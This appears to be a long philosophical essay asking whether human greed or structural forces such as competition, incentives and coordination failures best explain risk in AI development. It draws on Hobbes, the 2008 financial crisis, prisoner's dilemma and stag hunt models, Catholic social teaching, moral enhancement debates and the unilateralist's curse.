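# Is human greed the root cause of dangerous technology? Moral and structural explanations of risk in AI development

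## What does it mean to call greed the root cause?

People explain technological danger in two main ways. A moral explanation attributes harm to the bad character or motives of the people who caused it. A structural explanation attributes it to their rules, rewards, rivals and information, and holds that different people in the same situation would have acted much the same. Politicians and economists argued over which explanation fit the financial crisis of 2008. The same debate now concerns why a few artificial intelligence companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, compete to build the most capable general models while several of their own leaders warn that such models could do enormous harm.

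A common answer is greed. A column in an Indian newspaper, The Free Press Journal's *Ai & Morality…Are We Expecting Too Much…*, puts "unsatiable greed and desire for power" behind the whole of human history and finds both at work in individuals, companies and nations. Otchere (2026), in *Growth mania is fueling dangerous advances in AI*, describes a few members of a technological elite who gamble with everyone's future and have asked nobody's consent. For Cook, in *Super-intelligent AI won’t kill us*, the people to worry about are the billionaires. These writers differ in what they fear, but one argument would serve them all:

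1. People build dangerous technologies by choice.
2. The choices that make the technologies dangerous spring from greed or selfishness.
3. Without greed and selfishness, people would not make those choices.
4. So greed is the root cause of the danger.

This argument has at least two gaps. It starts from "greed or selfishness" but ends with greed alone. And even if all its premises are true, they show only that the danger requires bad motives, not that bad motives are its most important cause.

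The least contested part of the claim is that people choose to build the technology. The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that actions that begin in fear are as voluntary as those that begin in covetousness or ambition. On his view, a company that builds because it fears its rivals still has a real choice. The dispute is over which motives lie behind the choices, and whether other motives would have led to different choices.

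### Self-interest, selfishness and greed

Self-interest means giving weight to one's own good. It need not be excessive or wrong, and it can even be a reason for caution. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI have all backed calls to slow AI down. In *The men building AI want us to fear it*, Samrat X and Sharma (2026) suspect that these calls may serve the men's own interests, but they also think that dismissing the danger for that reason could be catastrophic.

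Selfishness means weighing one's own good more heavily against the good of others than is justified. *Τεχνητή νοημοσύνη* (2026), an article in the Greek newspaper Ta Nea, gives a possible example. Musk's Grok tools stayed on long enough for people to misuse them, which raises the question of whether someone was making money from a harmful practice. Leaving them on was selfish if xAI did it for the revenue while strangers bore the harm, but perhaps negligent if its staff were slow to understand what was happening.

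Greed is a lasting desire for more money, power or status that no amount satisfies. OpenAI, for example, has brought adverts into ChatGPT, a move Ta Nea also discusses. AI companies are spending investors' capital at a historic rate, and a company that sells adverts to pay its bills is acting from self-interest. An owner who kept adding adverts after every bill was paid, because no sum was ever enough, would be greedy, though the adverts would look the same on the screen.

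Psychologists have tried to measure this insatiability. The Dispositional Greed Scale asks people how much they agree with statements such as "One can never have too much money". In three surveys, of 145, 302 and 346 people, Zeelenberg, Evans and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling greed and self-interest*, found that greed measured this way is distinct from both self-interest and concern for others. Ordinary usage is looser. When Seuntjens, Zeelenberg and colleagues, in *Defining greed*, asked American and Dutch participants what the word brings to mind, "self-interested" and "never satisfied" were both central features, while ambition was much less central. So a reader who hears that AI companies are greedy may take this to mean that the companies are self-interested, which is true of nearly every company and explains little.

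In practice, greed and selfishness can also occur separately. A greedy person can get rich by honest trade, while a man content with his modest factory can selfishly poison a river to keep it.

### Gain, safety and reputation

Motives other than greed can lead to the same dangerous act. Hobbes named three principal causes of quarrel among people with no common power to keep them in check. Competition makes people attack for gain, "diffidence" (his word for distrust) for safety, and glory for reputation. Similarly, an AI company might release a model before its testers have finished because customers are waiting, because a rival it distrusts is about to release one, or because its founders want to be remembered as the first. Only the wish for customers' money looks much like greed in the everyday sense, and even that may be ordinary self-interest.

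Ambition should be considered separately from greed, since reaching the goal can satisfy an ambitious person but not a greedy one. ITWeb's opinion piece *We need AI governance, not superintelligence hype* identifies leaders "whose ambition exceeds their judgement" as the gravest threat, a criticism that would apply even to a founder with no interest in money. Curiosity is not among Hobbes's three causes of quarrel, but it belongs on a list of reasons for inventing things, since some researchers train a model largely to find out whether it will work.

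Fear and greed can be very hard to tell apart from the outside. SparkNotes' *Human nature* quotes another passage of *Leviathan*, in which Hobbes ascribes to all mankind a restless desire for "power after power" that ends only in death. Although this sounds like greed, Hobbes explains that people often could live contentedly with moderate power but cannot be sure of keeping what they have without acquiring more. A company that raises ever larger sums and builds ever larger data centres could be driven by either greed or fear.

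Hobbes also gives character a role. He says some people enjoy conquest and pursue it further than their security requires. Others who would be glad to live "within modest bounds" then have to expand too, because they could not survive for long on defence alone. The appetite of a few people and the lack of any authority over them together determine how everyone else behaves, so the explanation is partly moral and partly structural. But Hobbes does not condemn the passions, which he calls "in themselves no Sin".

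Defining greed broadly enough to include fear, curiosity and the desire for glory would protect the greed argument from these objections. Greed would then lie behind every dangerous choice, but only because every motive would count as greed, and no fact about AI companies could count against the claim.

### Three tests of a root cause

Calling greed the root cause of dangerous technology means that removing greed would prevent the harm such technology does, along with similar harms, and that greed is not merely the effect of some other cause.

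Calling greed the root cause could mean any of three things. It could mean that greed is necessary for the harm, which is false if people who build from fear or curiosity would have produced the same danger. It could mean that greed is sufficient for the harm. Hardly any cause is sufficient alone, and a greedy person with no means of building AI endangers nobody with it, so the fairer question is whether greed would be enough given the money, talent and computers that the industry already has. Or it could mean that changing greed would change the outcome more than changing anything else would. Every house fire needs oxygen, but a fire investigator looks at the wiring because it differs between the house that burned and the house next door, and because an electrician can fix it.

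The claim that nobody would make the dangerous choices without greed means only that greed is necessary for them. It is also ambiguous about whose greed would have to disappear. If one chief executive stopped wanting money, the board might appoint another who still did. If everybody stopped wanting it, a great deal would change, but nobody knows how to bring that about. An argument is somewhat misleading if it draws its plausibility from the case where everybody loses their greed but its practical advice from the case where one executive does.

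Greed may also be partly an effect. *The good, bad and ugly of dispositional greed* (Zeelenberg and Breugelmans, 2022), a review of the psychology of greed, cites a survey of about 120,000 Dutch employees in which greed was higher in banking, insurance, real estate and the extractive industries, and lower in education, healthcare and government. Greedy people may choose banking, or banking may make people greedy. Zeelenberg and Breugelmans see some support for the second explanation in a separate finding that an economics education increases greed. To the extent that the job makes people greedy, greed has an earlier cause and is not itself the root.

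### What structural explanation claims

*What is a (Social) Structural Explanation?* (Haslanger, 2015) builds a general account of structural explanation on an example the philosopher Alan Garfinkel gave in 1981. A teacher decides before the exam that a class of fifty will receive one A, 24 Bs and 25 Cs. Mary writes an original and thoughtful paper and gets the A. Her paper's originality and thoughtfulness are not enough to explain the grade, because even if ten students had written such papers, nine of them would have gone without an A. Mary got the A because her paper was the best. The teacher's curve, rather than anything about Mary or the other students, explains why the class had only one A to win.

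Whether greed counts as the root cause depends largely on what exactly one is asking. For Garfinkel and Haslanger, an explanation answers a question that contains a contrast. Facts about Mary and Bob can explain why Mary got the A and Bob did not, but explaining why there was one A rather than ten requires facts about the grading. Similarly, if one AI company cuts its safety testing and a competitor does not, the character of the person in charge may well explain the difference. If every company in the industry cuts testing, facts about one person's character seem like the wrong kind of explanation. I suspect that some of the disagreement between people who favour moral explanations and people who favour structural ones arises because they have different contrasts in mind.

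The structural explanation still holds when the people change because, as Haslanger argues, people under similar constraints tend to act in similar ways even when their histories, psychologies and attitudes differ. She also borrows the philosopher Fred Dretske's distinction between the event that triggers a process and whatever makes that process lead to one result rather than another. Under this distinction, greed and structure can both be causes of the same decision. An executive's greed might trigger the decision, while the market and the law would explain why it was a decision to skip tests, when in another industry the same greed might have led to a better product.

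A standing objection to structural explanations is that only people act, and a rule or a market can presumably affect them only through their beliefs and desires. Haslanger grants that beliefs come in between, but holds that the structure explains why so many people in the same position have the same beliefs and make the same choice. Ross, a philosopher of science, treats social structure as a cause that constrains what happens. Motives still matter on this view, but they only have to be common enough that almost anyone in the position would have them. How much choice a position leaves people is a separate, empirical question. Few industries constrain their members as tightly as Garfinkel's grading curve, which fixes the number of As exactly.

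### Is greed as constant as gravity?

In October 2008, as banks were failing, John McCain's presidential campaign blamed money-hungry fund managers, and the Australian prime minister Kevin Rudd announced that the era of "greed is good" was over (Berg, 2008, *Why greed's just too small a word to hang a crisis on*). Economists soon objected. Lawrence White, who favours free markets, wrote in Cato Unbound's *About this Issue*, an exchange between four economists, that greed "is always around", so it can no more explain a cluster of bad loans than gravity can explain a cluster of plane crashes. MacEwan made the same point in *The Greed Fallacy*, published in the left-wing magazine *Dollars & Sense*, arguing that if greed were the cause, "we would be in financial crisis pretty much all the time".

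A change can only be explained by something else that changed. White pointed to interest rates and housing policy. The Federal Reserve, the American central bank, cut its main rate from 6.25 percent at the start of 2001 to 1 percent in mid-2003, and federal agencies pressed lenders to make riskier mortgages. The share of mortgages below prime quality rose from under 10 percent in 2001 to 23 percent in 2006. One can reject this diagnosis, as many economists do, and still accept the logic. By the same logic, if dishwasher makers are as greedy as AI developers, greed cannot explain why AI is more dangerous than dishwashers.

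But the comparison with gravity leaves open whether the danger requires greed. Gravity is a cause of every plane crash, and a constant can be necessary for a harm without explaining why the harm is worse this year than last. White's objection counts only against using greed to explain why the danger differs between periods and industries.

It also assumes that greed is constant, but greed varies between people. Zeelenberg and Breugelmans report a sample of 1,300 people whose scores on a five-point greed scale averaged 2.49, with a standard deviation of 0.88. Most people fell in the middle and a few at either end, and they describe these differences as stable over time. An industry that attracted the greediest people could be more dangerous for that reason. To show this for AI, researchers would have to compare its developers with, say, the makers of medical scanners, on a scale that relies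 on people to report their own greed. Even for the 2008 financial crisis, Zeelenberg and Breugelmans call the evidence that greed was the cause "mostly anecdotal".

William Black, an economist and lawyer, replied to White in Cato Unbound. White had also argued that greedy people aim at profits, not losses. Black answered that under a bad pay scheme they aim at whatever triggers the bonus. If a lender's chief executive is paid according to short-term accounting profit, he does well by making bad loans quickly, because bad borrowers agree to pay more and the losses arrive later. Black cites a speech from 2000 by the head of internal audit at Fannie Mae, the giant American mortgage buyer. He told his auditors, whose job was to check the accounts, that they must have the earnings target of 6.46 dollars a share "branded in your brains", and reminded them how much of their own money depended on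 it. Black argues that regulators could have checked such schemes but did not.

Other evidence fits Black's account. One study in Zeelenberg and Breugelmans's review found that greed predicted corruption only where people believed corruption was common. FEE, a free-market foundation that shares few of Black's political views, also holds that people become more reckless when they expect others to absorb their losses.

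This reply keeps greed as a cause but weakens the claim that it is the root cause. In Black's account, pay and supervision changed, while the bankers of the 2000s need not have been greedier than their predecessors.

### The prisoner's dilemma

Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can describe a situation separately from the people in it. Its best-known example is the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two AI companies, A and B, must each decide whether to test a new model fully or cut the testing short, without knowing what the other will decide. The numbers below are their profits, with A's listed first.

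| | B tests fully | B cuts testing |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests fully** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A cuts testing** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Here, full testing counts as cooperating and cutting testing counts as defecting. Game theorists call the four possible profits the temptation (T = 5, for defecting against a cooperator), the reward (R = 3, when both cooperate), the punishment (P = 1, when both defect), and the sucker's payoff (S = 0, for cooperating with a defector). Any game with T > R > P > S has the same incentive structure.

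If B tests, A earns 5 by cutting and 3 by testing. If B cuts, A earns 1 by cutting and 0 by testing. So A earns more by cutting whatever B does, and the same holds for B. Both therefore cut and earn 1 each, though each would have earned 3 if both had tested. This outcome is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither company can gain by changing only its own choice. A company that went back to full testing alone would drop from 1 to 0. No other outcome is an equilibrium. If both test, either can go from 3 to 5 by cutting, and if only one tests, it can go from 0 to 1 by cutting too.

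The prisoner's dilemma does not require greedy players. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) points out that the payoffs need not represent self-interest, and that people who rationally pursue any goals, including generous ones, can all end up with less of what they want.

A has two separate reasons to cut. If B cooperates by testing, A gains 2 by cutting, which is the temptation gap (T − R = 5 − 3). If B defects by cutting, A is still better off by 1 if it cuts too, which is the fear gap (P − S = 1 − 0). Experimenters such as Mantilla (2012), in *Redistributive Inequality in Cooperation Dilemmas*, call these gaps "greed" and "fear". The labels are convenient but misleading, because both gaps come from the payoff table and would be the same however selfless the person running A was.

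Character affects how much those profits matter to the saint. (The gaps belong to the situation when the numbers are money. If the numbers measured everything a player cares about, they would already reflect character, and the gaps would differ from person to person.) Suppose whoever runs A values each unit of B's profit at w units of A's own, so that w is 0 for someone who cares only about A. When B tests, testing is worth 3 + 3w to that person and cutting is worth 5, so that person prefers cutting only if w is below 2/3. When B cuts, testing is worth 5w and cutting is worth 1 + w, so that person prefers cutting only if w is below 1/4. Enough goodwill between the two companies therefore ends the dilemma without changing the table.

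A fine on cutting ends it too. With a fine of 3, cutting brings A 2 instead of 5 when B tests, and −2 instead of 1 when B cuts. Testing now pays better in both cases, so even the greediest manager will test. The fine only has to exceed 2, the most a company can gain by cutting instead of testing, while a change of heart has to make managers value a competitor's profit at two thirds of their own. But someone must have the power to impose the fine on both companies, and no one has that power in Hobbes's state of war.

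## What is the case for blaming human selfishness?

A fine for cutting safety tests would end the two companies' dilemma, but somebody has to want the fine enough to introduce it. Defenders of the moral explanation can argue that people write the rules that reward carelessness, and that those who profit from a bad rule tend to defend it. Greed would then affect both the rules and the choices people make under them.

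Theologians, philosophers and political critics have all argued along these lines, though they do not all blame the same vice.

### Sin and the structures it leaves behind

In May 2026 Pope Leo XIV devoted an encyclical, a formal letter of Catholic teaching, to artificial intelligence. According to the Vatican's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026), he signed it on the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, in which Leo XIII addressed the conflict between capital and labour in the industrial age.

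Leo writes of a "Babel syndrome" and draws on Saint Augustine's idea of two loves. In both, the trouble comes from what people want. In Genesis, the builders of Babel plan a tower that will reach heaven because they want to make a name for themselves. Augustine, writing in the fifth century, divided humanity into two cities according to what people love most. Love of self, to the point of contempt for God, made the earthly city, and love of God, to the point of contempt for self, made the heavenly one. Augustine thought the earthly city craved domination as well as wealth, so his diagnosis would also fit a founder who gives his fortune away but cannot bear to let anyone else be in charge.

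Self-love of this kind is as old as Babel, though, so it meets the same objection as the constant greed of the 2008 debate.

John Paul II's version of the religious argument includes something that does change over time. John Paul II, in *Sollicitudo rei socialis* (1987), asked why poor countries had developed so little since Paul VI wrote about them twenty years earlier. He accepted that the reasons were partly economic and political, but thought an analysis that stopped there would be incomplete. Behind them he saw "structures of sin". His reasoning goes roughly as follows:

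1. Individuals introduce harmful arrangements, strengthen them and make them hard to remove.
2. They do this sinfully, typically out of an "all-consuming desire for profit" or a thirst for power.
3. Once in place, the arrangements spread and lead other people into sin.
4. So people have to change morally before they can replace the arrangements with better ones.

The third step in John Paul's account is close to a structural explanation, since a bad arrangement can shape the conduct of people who had no part in creating it. But he insists that people began the arrangement and keep it going. In a note he quotes his own earlier teaching that "the real responsibility, then, lies with individuals", because a situation cannot itself act well or badly.

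He blames people who cause an evil or exploit it, and also people who could have limited it but failed to out of laziness, fear or indifference. He even blames those who "take refuge in the supposed impossibility of changing the world". An AI executive who says that nobody can stop the race, and who has never tried, would probably belong in this last group.

John Paul's own example was the Cold War. The Los Angeles Times' *Pope Blames East-West Rivalry for Third World Ills* reported that he named the rivalry between the American and Soviet blocs as the main reason for the widening gap between rich and poor countries, and condemned an "unacceptably exaggerated concern for security". The example is slightly awkward for him because the two sins he treats as typical are the pursuit of profit and of power, while a bloc that arms because the other is arming may be acting mainly from fear. He would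 answer that fear is no excuse, and that leaders can choose to turn distrust into collaboration. That may be true, but it makes his diagnosis broader than greed.

The most serious objection is to John Paul's claim that structures of sin are "rooted in personal sin". Suppose a few people in a hurry cut across a lawn and wear a path, which later walkers follow without a selfish thought. The path is rooted in the first walkers' impatience, but making everyone patient today would not bring the grass back, while a low fence might. Harmful arrangements can also begin innocently. Investors may reward the company that releases its products fastest simply because customers want useful products soon, and this reward becomes dangerous only once the products themselves are dangerous.

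John Paul could reply that somebody still has to put up the fence, and that nobody would bother without some solidarity, the virtue he recommends. By solidarity he means a lasting determination to work for the common good, as opposed to vague compassion. This is a good reply, but it shows only that reform needs public spirit. A town can lack public spirit because its people are greedy, because they are tired, or because each of them assumes that someone else will do the work.

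His third step also counts against calling greed the root cause. If structures produce new sins, some of today's greed is an effect of structures that earlier people built.

### Minds made for small groups

In *Unfit for the Future* (2012), the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu also trace the danger to human failings, but they attribute those failings to evolution rather than sin. They argue that humans lack the moral psychology to handle their own technology.

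According to this argument, humans lived for most of their history in societies small enough for everybody to know everybody else, with tools that affected only their immediate surroundings and the near future. Evolution favoured people who cooperated within their group, because cooperative groups competed better against others. As a result, people care a great deal about family and friends and very little about strangers, and more about next week than about the next century. Their sympathy does not grow with the number of victims, and they feel less responsible for harm they allow than for harm they cause.

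These limits mattered less when people had only simple tools. But since the mid-twentieth century, a few states have been able to destroy the world with nuclear weapons. Persson and Savulescu (2011), in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, expect that perhaps millions of people will acquire similar power this century, through biological weapons, nanotechnology, artificial intelligence or cyberterrorism. They doubt that moral education alone can make people good enough to be trusted with it, so they call for research into moral enhancement by biological means, such as drugs or genetic modification.

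Greed plays almost no part in the argument, and the list of failings overlaps only partly with selfishness. For example, a father who saves for his own daughter and ignores other people's grandchildren is not putting his own good first.

Persson and Savulescu's argument depends heavily on their claim that it is easier to harm than to help. They pointed to the 2007 shooting at Virginia Tech, where one man killed 32 people within minutes, and said that almost nobody ever gets to save 32 lives that quickly. The bioethicist John Harris, in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (2010), called this "manifestly absurd". In December 2009 a passenger overpowered a man who was trying to blow up an airliner with 290 people on board, and probably saved them all, and a vaccination programme can save millions.

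Persson and Savulescu replied that they were comparing opportunities to kill with opportunities to save. Anyone who drives through a city could kill several people on any day by ploughing into a crowd, but can save several people only when something else has already put them in danger. They also compared a life to a house of cards, which stands only while nearly all its cards are in place, so removing one can bring it down. They estimated generously that the World Health Organization's smallpox eradication campaign took ten years to save 300 million lives, and argued that a coordinated release of the virus at every major airport could kill as many people much faster. They seem to be right, at least for technologies where attack is easier than defence.

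They then argue that even if hardly anybody wants to kill millions of people, a large enough population will contain someone who does. Suppose that *n* people have the means, and that each has an independent chance *p* of using them in a given year. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a million people and a chance of one in a million each, this is about 63 percent a year. If moral enhancement halved everyone's *p*, it would still be about 39 percent. But if only a thousand people had the means, with their characters unchanged, it would be 0.1 percent.

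These figures are invented, but the formula applies generally. When *p* is small, the danger depends almost entirely on *p* times *n*, so halving the number of people with access reduces it about as much as halving their malice. The argument is therefore no reason to prioritize improving character over restricting access. To choose between them, one would have to know whether it is easier to make people a thousand times less malicious or to cut the number with access to the weapons by a factor of a thousand.

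Harris also objected that wickedness is not the only problem. He cited the astronomer Martin Rees, who warned that a global village will have its global village idiots and that one could be too many. Nuclear accidents such as Chernobyl show that negligence can also threaten massive harm. Persson and Savulescu accept this and claim only that moral improvement is necessary for safety, not sufficient. This is a fair answer, but it leaves moral failings as one cause among several.

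Harris's best-known objection is about freedom. In John Milton's *Paradise Lost*, God says that he made man "sufficient to have stood, though free to fall". Harris argues that if a treatment made it impossible for people to do wrong, their good behaviour would be neither chosen nor virtuous. He prefers education and improvements in general intelligence, and points out that education, public disapproval and law have greatly reduced racism over the past century without anyone altering people's brains.

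Persson and Savulescu reply that, on either of two views of freedom, a morally enhanced person is as free as someone who is virtuous by nature and would never consider poisoning a city. If people can be free even though causes fully determine what they do, then a treatment that causes them to do more often what they already think good takes no freedom away. If people are free only because nothing fully determines their choices, then their freedom limits how well any treatment can work.

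The dilemma deals with the freedom of people who have already had the treatment and leaves open who may decide to treat them. *The epidemiology of moral bioenhancement* recounts that Persson and Savulescu at first wanted enhancement to be compulsory for everyone, because the people most likely to destroy the world are the least likely to volunteer, but that they have since moved away from that view. Harris's worry is a stronger objection to compulsory enhancement than to enhancement itself.

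Alexander Andersson (2014) objected in *Moral Enhancement Won't Work For The Very Reason It Is Claimed* that moral enhancement would fail in practice because of the same defects that make it desirable. Voters who will not pay a carbon tax to help people in the next century may be no more willing to take a drug for them.

Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell doubt that the defects are so fixed. In *Toward a Naturalistic Theory of Moral Progress* (2016), they argue that people develop a narrow, group-based morality in response to signs of threat from outsiders, much as some water fleas grow armour only if they detect a predator's chemicals in the water. Where people grow up safe and prosperous, their concern can widen to include other races and nations, and even animals. Institutions can help by reducing disease, scarcity and conflict. They can also get people to treat foreigners as equals without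 having to love them, and the threat of punishment changes behaviour more than any drug now available. But this progress is fragile, and their book *The Evolution of Moral Progress* calls inclusive morality a "luxury good" that harsh conditions can take away.

In reply, Persson and Savulescu (2017), in *Moral Hard‐Wiring and Moral Enhancement*, point to failings that do not depend on any outside threat. Nepotism flourishes in palaces, and people neglect future generations, who do not threaten them. Only a few rich democracies have met the United Nations' old target of giving 0.7 percent of national output in aid, whatever they say about human equality. As for institutions, diplomats have had workable plans on climate and poverty for decades. In a democracy, voters have to elect politicians who will adopt such plans, and Persson and Savulescu think too few voters care enough to do so.

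This is the strongest point in Persson and Savulescu's favor, but Andersson's objection is that it also counts against them, because voters would have to support enhancement too. They more or less concede this. By 2017 they were defending biological enhancement only as one method among many, and they accepted that suitable treatments might never exist. They also admitted that worldwide enhancement and worldwide institutional reform both look utopian.

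The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Persson and Savulescu accept that threats make people more hostile to outsiders, and Buchanan and Powell accept that this tendency evolved. If people care less about strangers when they feel threatened, then selfishness is partly an effect of the situation, and a race between rival companies or countries may produce it. If the limits on people's concern for strangers are instead as fixed as Persson and Savulescu believe, then human nature has not changed, so the danger must have grown because of new technology.

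### Gambling with other people's lives

Political critics blame particular people rather than the whole species. Otchere, for example, accuses them of gambling without anyone's consent, and The Free Press Journal's column gives greed as the motive. The combined argument is that the builders of advanced AI know it might do enormous harm to everyone, that they would get most of the wealth and power, and that anyone who imposes such a risk on others for his own gain is selfish.

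A rough calculation shows how strong this argument can be. Suppose a founder thinks his project has a one in 100 chance of killing everyone, including him. He counts his own death as a loss of 1 and the money and fame of success as a gain of 0.05, which means he would accept a risk of nearly one in 20 of dying to get them. If he cares only about himself, he expects to gain 0.99 × 0.05, or about 0.05, and to lose 0.01, so he goes ahead.

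Now suppose he gives each of the other eight billion people a weight *w*, where his own weight is 1. His expected loss becomes 0.01 × (1 + 8,000,000,000*w*), which exceeds his expected gain once *w* is more than about one two-billionth. So a person who took this gamble purely for his own benefit would have to care almost nothing about other people. Persson and Savulescu would add that the end of all worthwhile life, which they call "Ultimate Harm", also destroys everything good that future generations would have had.

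But the founder may also believe that success would be worth 0.05 to everybody else, perhaps because it would cure their diseases. Then even a perfectly unselfish founder, with *w* equal to 1, would go ahead, since he expects each person to gain about 0.05 and lose 0.01. Because selfish and unselfish founders would both build the machine, whether the gamble is selfish depends on their beliefs and motives, which outsiders cannot see directly.

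Defenders of the moral explanation can reply that a sincere belief may still be a product of greed. Someone who stands to make a fortune may readily believe a low estimate of the risk, and never look hard for reasons to doubt it, while sincerely thinking he is acting for humanity. This is plausible, but they would have to show that people with the same information and less to gain see more danger.

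The complaint about consent does not depend on motive. A surgeon who operates on a patient without asking does wrong even if she is sure it will help and does it for free. Likewise, a founder who imposes a risk of death on billions of people makes a decision that is not his to make, even if he expects them all to be grateful. This may be the critics' most secure charge, but it is a charge of arrogance rather than greed, close to ITWeb's complaint about over-ambitious leaders.

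### Do the greediest people rise to the top?

Greed could be to blame even if most people are not greedy, as long as the greedy ones end up in charge. Only a few people can run a large company. If boards promote whoever brings in the most money, and investors back whoever promises the fastest growth, greedy people may have an advantage over colleagues who are content with less or who stop to worry about the consequences.

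An advantage in promotion can build up quickly. Suppose one junior manager in ten is greedy, and greedy managers are twice as likely as others to win each promotion. The odds that a given manager is greedy start at 1 to 9 and double with each promotion. After five promotions they are 32 to 9, so about 78 percent of the managers at that level are greedy, even though nobody has become greedier. With an advantage of only 10 percent at each step, the share after five promotions would be about 15 percent. Anyone making this argument therefore needs evidence of how large the advantage is.

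That evidence is weak. The Dutch survey of greed in different industries fits the argument but cannot show that promotion was the cause. Competition may also favour traits other than greed. If several founders estimate the danger of a new technology and the least worried one builds it first, the industry's leader will tend to be someone who underestimated the danger, whether or not they care about money.

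Even if the argument is right about AI companies, it is not obviously still a moral explanation. A basketball team's trials explain why everybody on the team is tall, but not why any particular player is. Similarly, a company's promotions might explain why its top managers are greedy without explaining what made any one of them so. If the question is why a certain chief executive released an unsafe product, the answer may be that he was greedy and that a more decent person in his job would have waited. That is a moral explanation, and it fails the usual test of a structural one, since different people in the same place would have acted differently. Why such people keep getting the job is a separate question, and the answer is the way companies choose them.

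This also differs from Hobbes's account, in which modest people have to become aggressive to survive, because here they stay modest and other people are promoted instead.

So the selection argument is also part moral and part structural. It depends on greed, because companies could not favour greedy people for promotion if there were none. But greed at the top largely results from how companies choose their leaders, so changing the criteria for promotion would do more than dismissing one greedy executive. A well-meaning board could try that on its own by choosing a chief executive who is content with slower growth, but the industry would be little safer if investors then moved their money to a competitor with a greedier one.

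## How can competition create danger when nobody is greedy?

Investors who leave a cautious company may move to a greedier competitor, but they may just as easily move to one that is frightened, over-optimistic or quicker. Competition can make a technology dangerous even if nobody involved is greedy, and theorists have described several ways this could happen.

### Fear without temptation

In the prisoner's dilemma, a company gains by cutting its safety tests even if it knows its competitor will test fully. Now suppose a faulty release by either company would put customers off both companies' models, so each earns most when both test.

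| | B tests fully | B cuts testing |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests fully** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A cuts testing** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after Jean-Jacques Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but any of whom can leave to catch a hare. The temptation gap is now −1 (T − R = 3 − 4), so a company that expects its competitor to test would lose by cutting its own tests. But the fear gap is 2 (P − S = 2 − 0). If B cuts its tests, A earns nothing by testing and 2 by cutting too. Each company's best choice therefore depends on what it expects the other to do, and the game has two Nash equilibria, one in which both companies test and one in which both cut.

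If A thinks B will test with probability *p*, it expects to earn 4*p* by testing and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) by cutting. Testing is better only if *p* is more than 2/3. If both companies put the chance at 60 percent, both will cut, and each will earn 2 instead of 4. Each company's decision to cut will then seem to confirm the other's distrust.

Goodwill is less of a cure here than in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose the head of A values B's profit exactly as much as A's own. If she is sure that B will cut, testing would bring the two companies a total of 3 and cutting would bring them 4, so she cuts too. In the prisoner's dilemma she would have tested whatever B did. Her goodwill still helps, because it lowers the confidence she needs in B from 2/3 to 1/6. (The calculation counts only the companies' profits. If A's tests also protected the public, she would have another reason to run them.)

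Scholars of international relations call a similar problem the security dilemma. A state that arms only to defend itself can look like one that plans to attack, so its neighbours arm too, and their weapons seem to confirm its fears. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, describe how AI could make this worse. A nuclear power deters attack by keeping weapons, for example on submarines, that would survive a first strike. If AI helped its enemies track the submarines, even a government that wanted only to defend itself would feel pressure to escalate first in a crisis.

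Bob Work, a former American deputy defence secretary, thought the United States would pursue autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did so and gained an advantage. A hunter in Rousseau's story reasons the same way, staying at his post unless he expects the others to leave.

Even when no company is greedy, the suspicion of greed can lead companies to cut their tests. If every company knew that the others did not want to cut corners, *p* would be close to 1 and they would all test. But a company might put *p* at 60 percent because it thinks that two in five of its rivals are greedy, and it would then cut its own tests even if none of them were. In a stag hunt, a false accusation of greed could therefore do nearly as much damage as greed itself. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, warn that treating companies as driven only by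 profit can be self-fulfilling.

### How careful companies disappear

A market can also become more dangerous while every company keeps the same safety policy. Suppose ten laboratories spend 5, 10, 15 and so on up to 50 percent of their budgets on safety. Their founders are equally decent but disagree about how much testing the models need. Each year, investors stop funding the laboratory that spends the largest share on safety, because it is the last to release anything, and it closes. After five years, the average share spent on safety has fallen from 27.5 to 15 percent, although none of the remaining laboratories has changed its policy and no founder has become greedier.

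*Meditations on Moloch* (2014), an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, made this kind of process famous. It describes "multipolar traps", in which people competing for one thing can get ahead by sacrificing something else they value. It argues that once one competitor has learned to do this, the others have to make the same sacrifice or lose their place to someone less scrupulous. The essay takes Moloch, an ancient god to whom people were said to sacrifice their children, from a poem by Allen Ginsberg.

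*Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a reply on the blog Nintil, calls the essay too pessimistic. It argues that Alexander seems to assume people are completely selfish, and that niceness can win if they are only 95 percent selfish.

Whether a little niceness is enough probably depends on who has it. In the example of the ten laboratories, it would make no difference how good the founders were, because the investors decide which laboratories survive. But a single foundation willing to fund the most careful laboratory could keep it open indefinitely. The reply therefore seems right about investors and customers, whose patience can protect a careful company, but less convincing about the competitors themselves.

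One can also object to describing Moloch as a force. Agreements between competitors take effort to invent and maintain, as vaccines do, and the lack of a vaccine doesn't cause infection. If the same is true of agreements, "lack of coordination" describes a missing remedy, and something else must push competitors toward danger. In the example, it is the investors' impatience. That could be greed, but the investors might also be running a pension fund and trying to keep their promises to retired teachers.

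### The unilateralist's curse

Danger can even arise among people who are neither greedy nor afraid of each other, if any one of them can act alone. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) gives the hypothetical example of twenty countries that could each cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles into the air. Nineteen decide that the risks are too great, but one decides that the benefits are greater and goes ahead.

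In their model, several people independently estimate how good or bad a project would be for everyone. Each estimate is the true value plus a random error, and each person goes ahead if her estimate is positive. Suppose the true value is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each person will wrongly go ahead only if her error is greater than 1, which happens about 16 percent of the time. The chance that at least one of *N* people goes ahead is 1 − (1 − 0.16)ᴺ, which is about 58 percent for five people and 97 percent for twenty.

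The formula is the same as for the risk from a million people with access to a terrible weapon, but with honest error in place of malice. The problem arises because the most optimistic person decides for everybody, and the more people there are, the more optimistic that person is likely to be. Bostrom and his co-authors stress that self-interest does not cause it. A general bias towards optimism does not cause it either, since people's estimates are as likely to be too low as too high.

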